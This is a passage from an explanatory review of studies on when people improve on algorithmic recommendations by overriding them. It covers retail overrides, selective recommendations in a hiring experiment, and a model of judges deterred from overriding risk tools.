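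They identify three situations in which a cap can still help, however much data there is:

- The algorithm lacks relevant knowledge. For example, the manager can see what the station around the corner is charging, but the software can't.
- The algorithm uses the wrong kind of model, such as a straight line for demand that doesn't follow one. A manager who simply remembers which price earned the most may avoid the resulting error.
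- The data contain errors. A simple rule may be less sensitive to a few wrong entries than the algorithm.

Only the first of these involves private context. In the other two, the person compensates for a flaw that developers might be able to fix. The child-welfare workers who disregarded faulty scores are a real example of the third.

### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Chen and colleagues also review field studies from business, where companies can measure results in profits or stock levels. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) used data from a field experiment on merchants who could change the recommendations of a central planning system. The merchants' changes lowered profits overall but raised them for growth-stage products, which had little sales history.

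This fits the idea that people help most when data are scarce. But merchants might also know more about new products, for example because suppliers talk to them about the latest lines. If scarce data are the reason, the company should phase out overrides as a product's sales history grows, whereas some overrides could remain useful for years if the reason is private information.

Either way, banning all the merchants' changes would have raised profits, but banning them only for established products would probably have raised profits more.

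Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment comparing human buyers with an algorithm that decided when to restock. The algorithm had fewer stockouts and less excess stock, but the experiment doesn't show whether buyers could have improved these results by occasionally overriding it. Research on how people adjust sales forecasts is also mixed. Adjustments can help when the forecast is poor or the person knows something relevant, but Chen and colleagues warn that the benefits may depend heavily on the setting.

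### Why past decisions don't reveal the best recommendations

If people help in some cases and do harm in others, an organisation could try to give recommendations only in cases that need one. McLaughlin and Spiess explain why records from before the organisation had an algorithm generally aren't enough to identify those cases.

Suppose a company has records of how managers assessed 200 job applicants without an algorithm, and knows which decisions were right. The managers were right about 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 90 of the 100 in group B. An algorithm would have been right about 80 in each group. From these figures, it seems that the company should give managers the algorithm's recommendations only for group A.

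That is correct if managers follow every recommendation. But suppose they follow one only when they are unsure. In group A, they are unsure about 60 applicants and would get 25 of them right on their own. In group B, they are unsure about 20 and would get 10 right. The algorithm gets 80% of applicants right, whether or not the managers are unsure about them.

| | Right decisions if the company gives recommendations for everybody | Right decisions if it gives them only for group A |
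|---|---|---|
| Managers follow every recommendation | 160 | **170** |
| Managers follow recommendations only when unsure | **179** | 173 |

Both rows have the same old records but different best policies. McLaughlin and Spiess write D_f(r) for the decision a person would make after receiving recommendation r from a system with rule f. Past decisions made without a system don't show D_f(r) for any system the company might introduce.

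The subscript f matters because people's reactions depend on the whole system. A manager may give more weight to a recommendation to hire if the system makes few of them. She may even decide differently on cases where the system makes no recommendation, since she can spend more time on them. A pilot of one system therefore may not show how people would respond to another.

Real hiring records also lack outcomes for rejected applicants (the "selective labels" problem), so without more assumptions the company can't even calculate what would have happened if managers had followed every recommendation.

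McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two approaches. A company with only old records could assume that people are more likely to accept advice where they would otherwise decide badly, and concentrate on the cases where people made mistakes. A company could also randomise recommendations and measure the results.

In an online experiment, researchers randomly assigned each participant one of several systems to use while making 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The researchers knew every applicant's ability. The best system was designed for people who follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants with this system achieved complementarity, doing better than both participants without one and the best algorithm alone.

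### When a recommendation discourages useful overrides

Recommendations can also make people reluctant to use what they know. In an earlier model, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, assume that people suffer an extra cost if they make a mistake after going against a recommendation, such as public criticism. Suppose a judge considers a needless detention to have a cost of 1 and a release followed by misconduct to have a cost of 3. She should release anybody whose risk is at most:

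1/(1 + 3) = 25%

If the tool recommends detention and she expects an extra cost of 2 for wrongly overriding it, her threshold becomes:

1/(1 + 3 + 2) = about 17%

The judge will now detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 20%, even though she thinks release would be better for society. The court's records will show that she followed the algorithm's recommendation, but not what she knew. This is similar to Albright's explanation of why Kentucky judges became more lenient when the state officially recommended leniency.

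In this model, a tool can sometimes improve decisions by making no recommendation when it is least certain, because the judge can then act on her own information without the extra penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that people relied more on advice when a system gave it only some of the time.

The hiring experiment and the radiology study both support giving people an algorithm's advice only in some cases. They differ on whether a person and an algorithm should work on the same case. The radiology study found that results would generally have been better if each case had gone to either the radiologist or the algorithm, while participants in the hiring experiment did best when they received advice on some cases. The results may differ because the hiring system was designed around how people respond to advice.

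### Which conditions recur

The evidence is strongest that people add value when they have relevant information the algorithm lacks. Contextual information helped the radiologists, the doctors in the bleeding study could pick out the sick patients among those with matching scores, and the city's high-skill judges made better decisions than a model trained on their own past choices. These studies used different methods in different fields. However, the bleeding study shows only that doctors had extra information, not that acting on it helped.

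People also need to know when their information should outweigh the recommendation. The forecasters misjudged this by averaging the two, the radiologists by double-counting information, and the low-skill judges by reacting to facts that weren't very predictive.

People also added more value where the algorithm was weak. This happened in laboratory tasks that people did better than the AI, with products that had little sales history, and when a fault corrupted a child-welfare score. The reasons probably differ, and better data or a repaired algorithm could remove some of these advantages.

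There is much less evidence on how to help people make better overrides. The 25% and 34% reductions in error come from one online forecasting task, and the success of selective recommendations comes from one hypothetical hiring task. The evidence for combining explanations with feedback, and for dividing the labor, comes from comparing different studies. The evidence for allowing overrides on new products comes from one field experiment.
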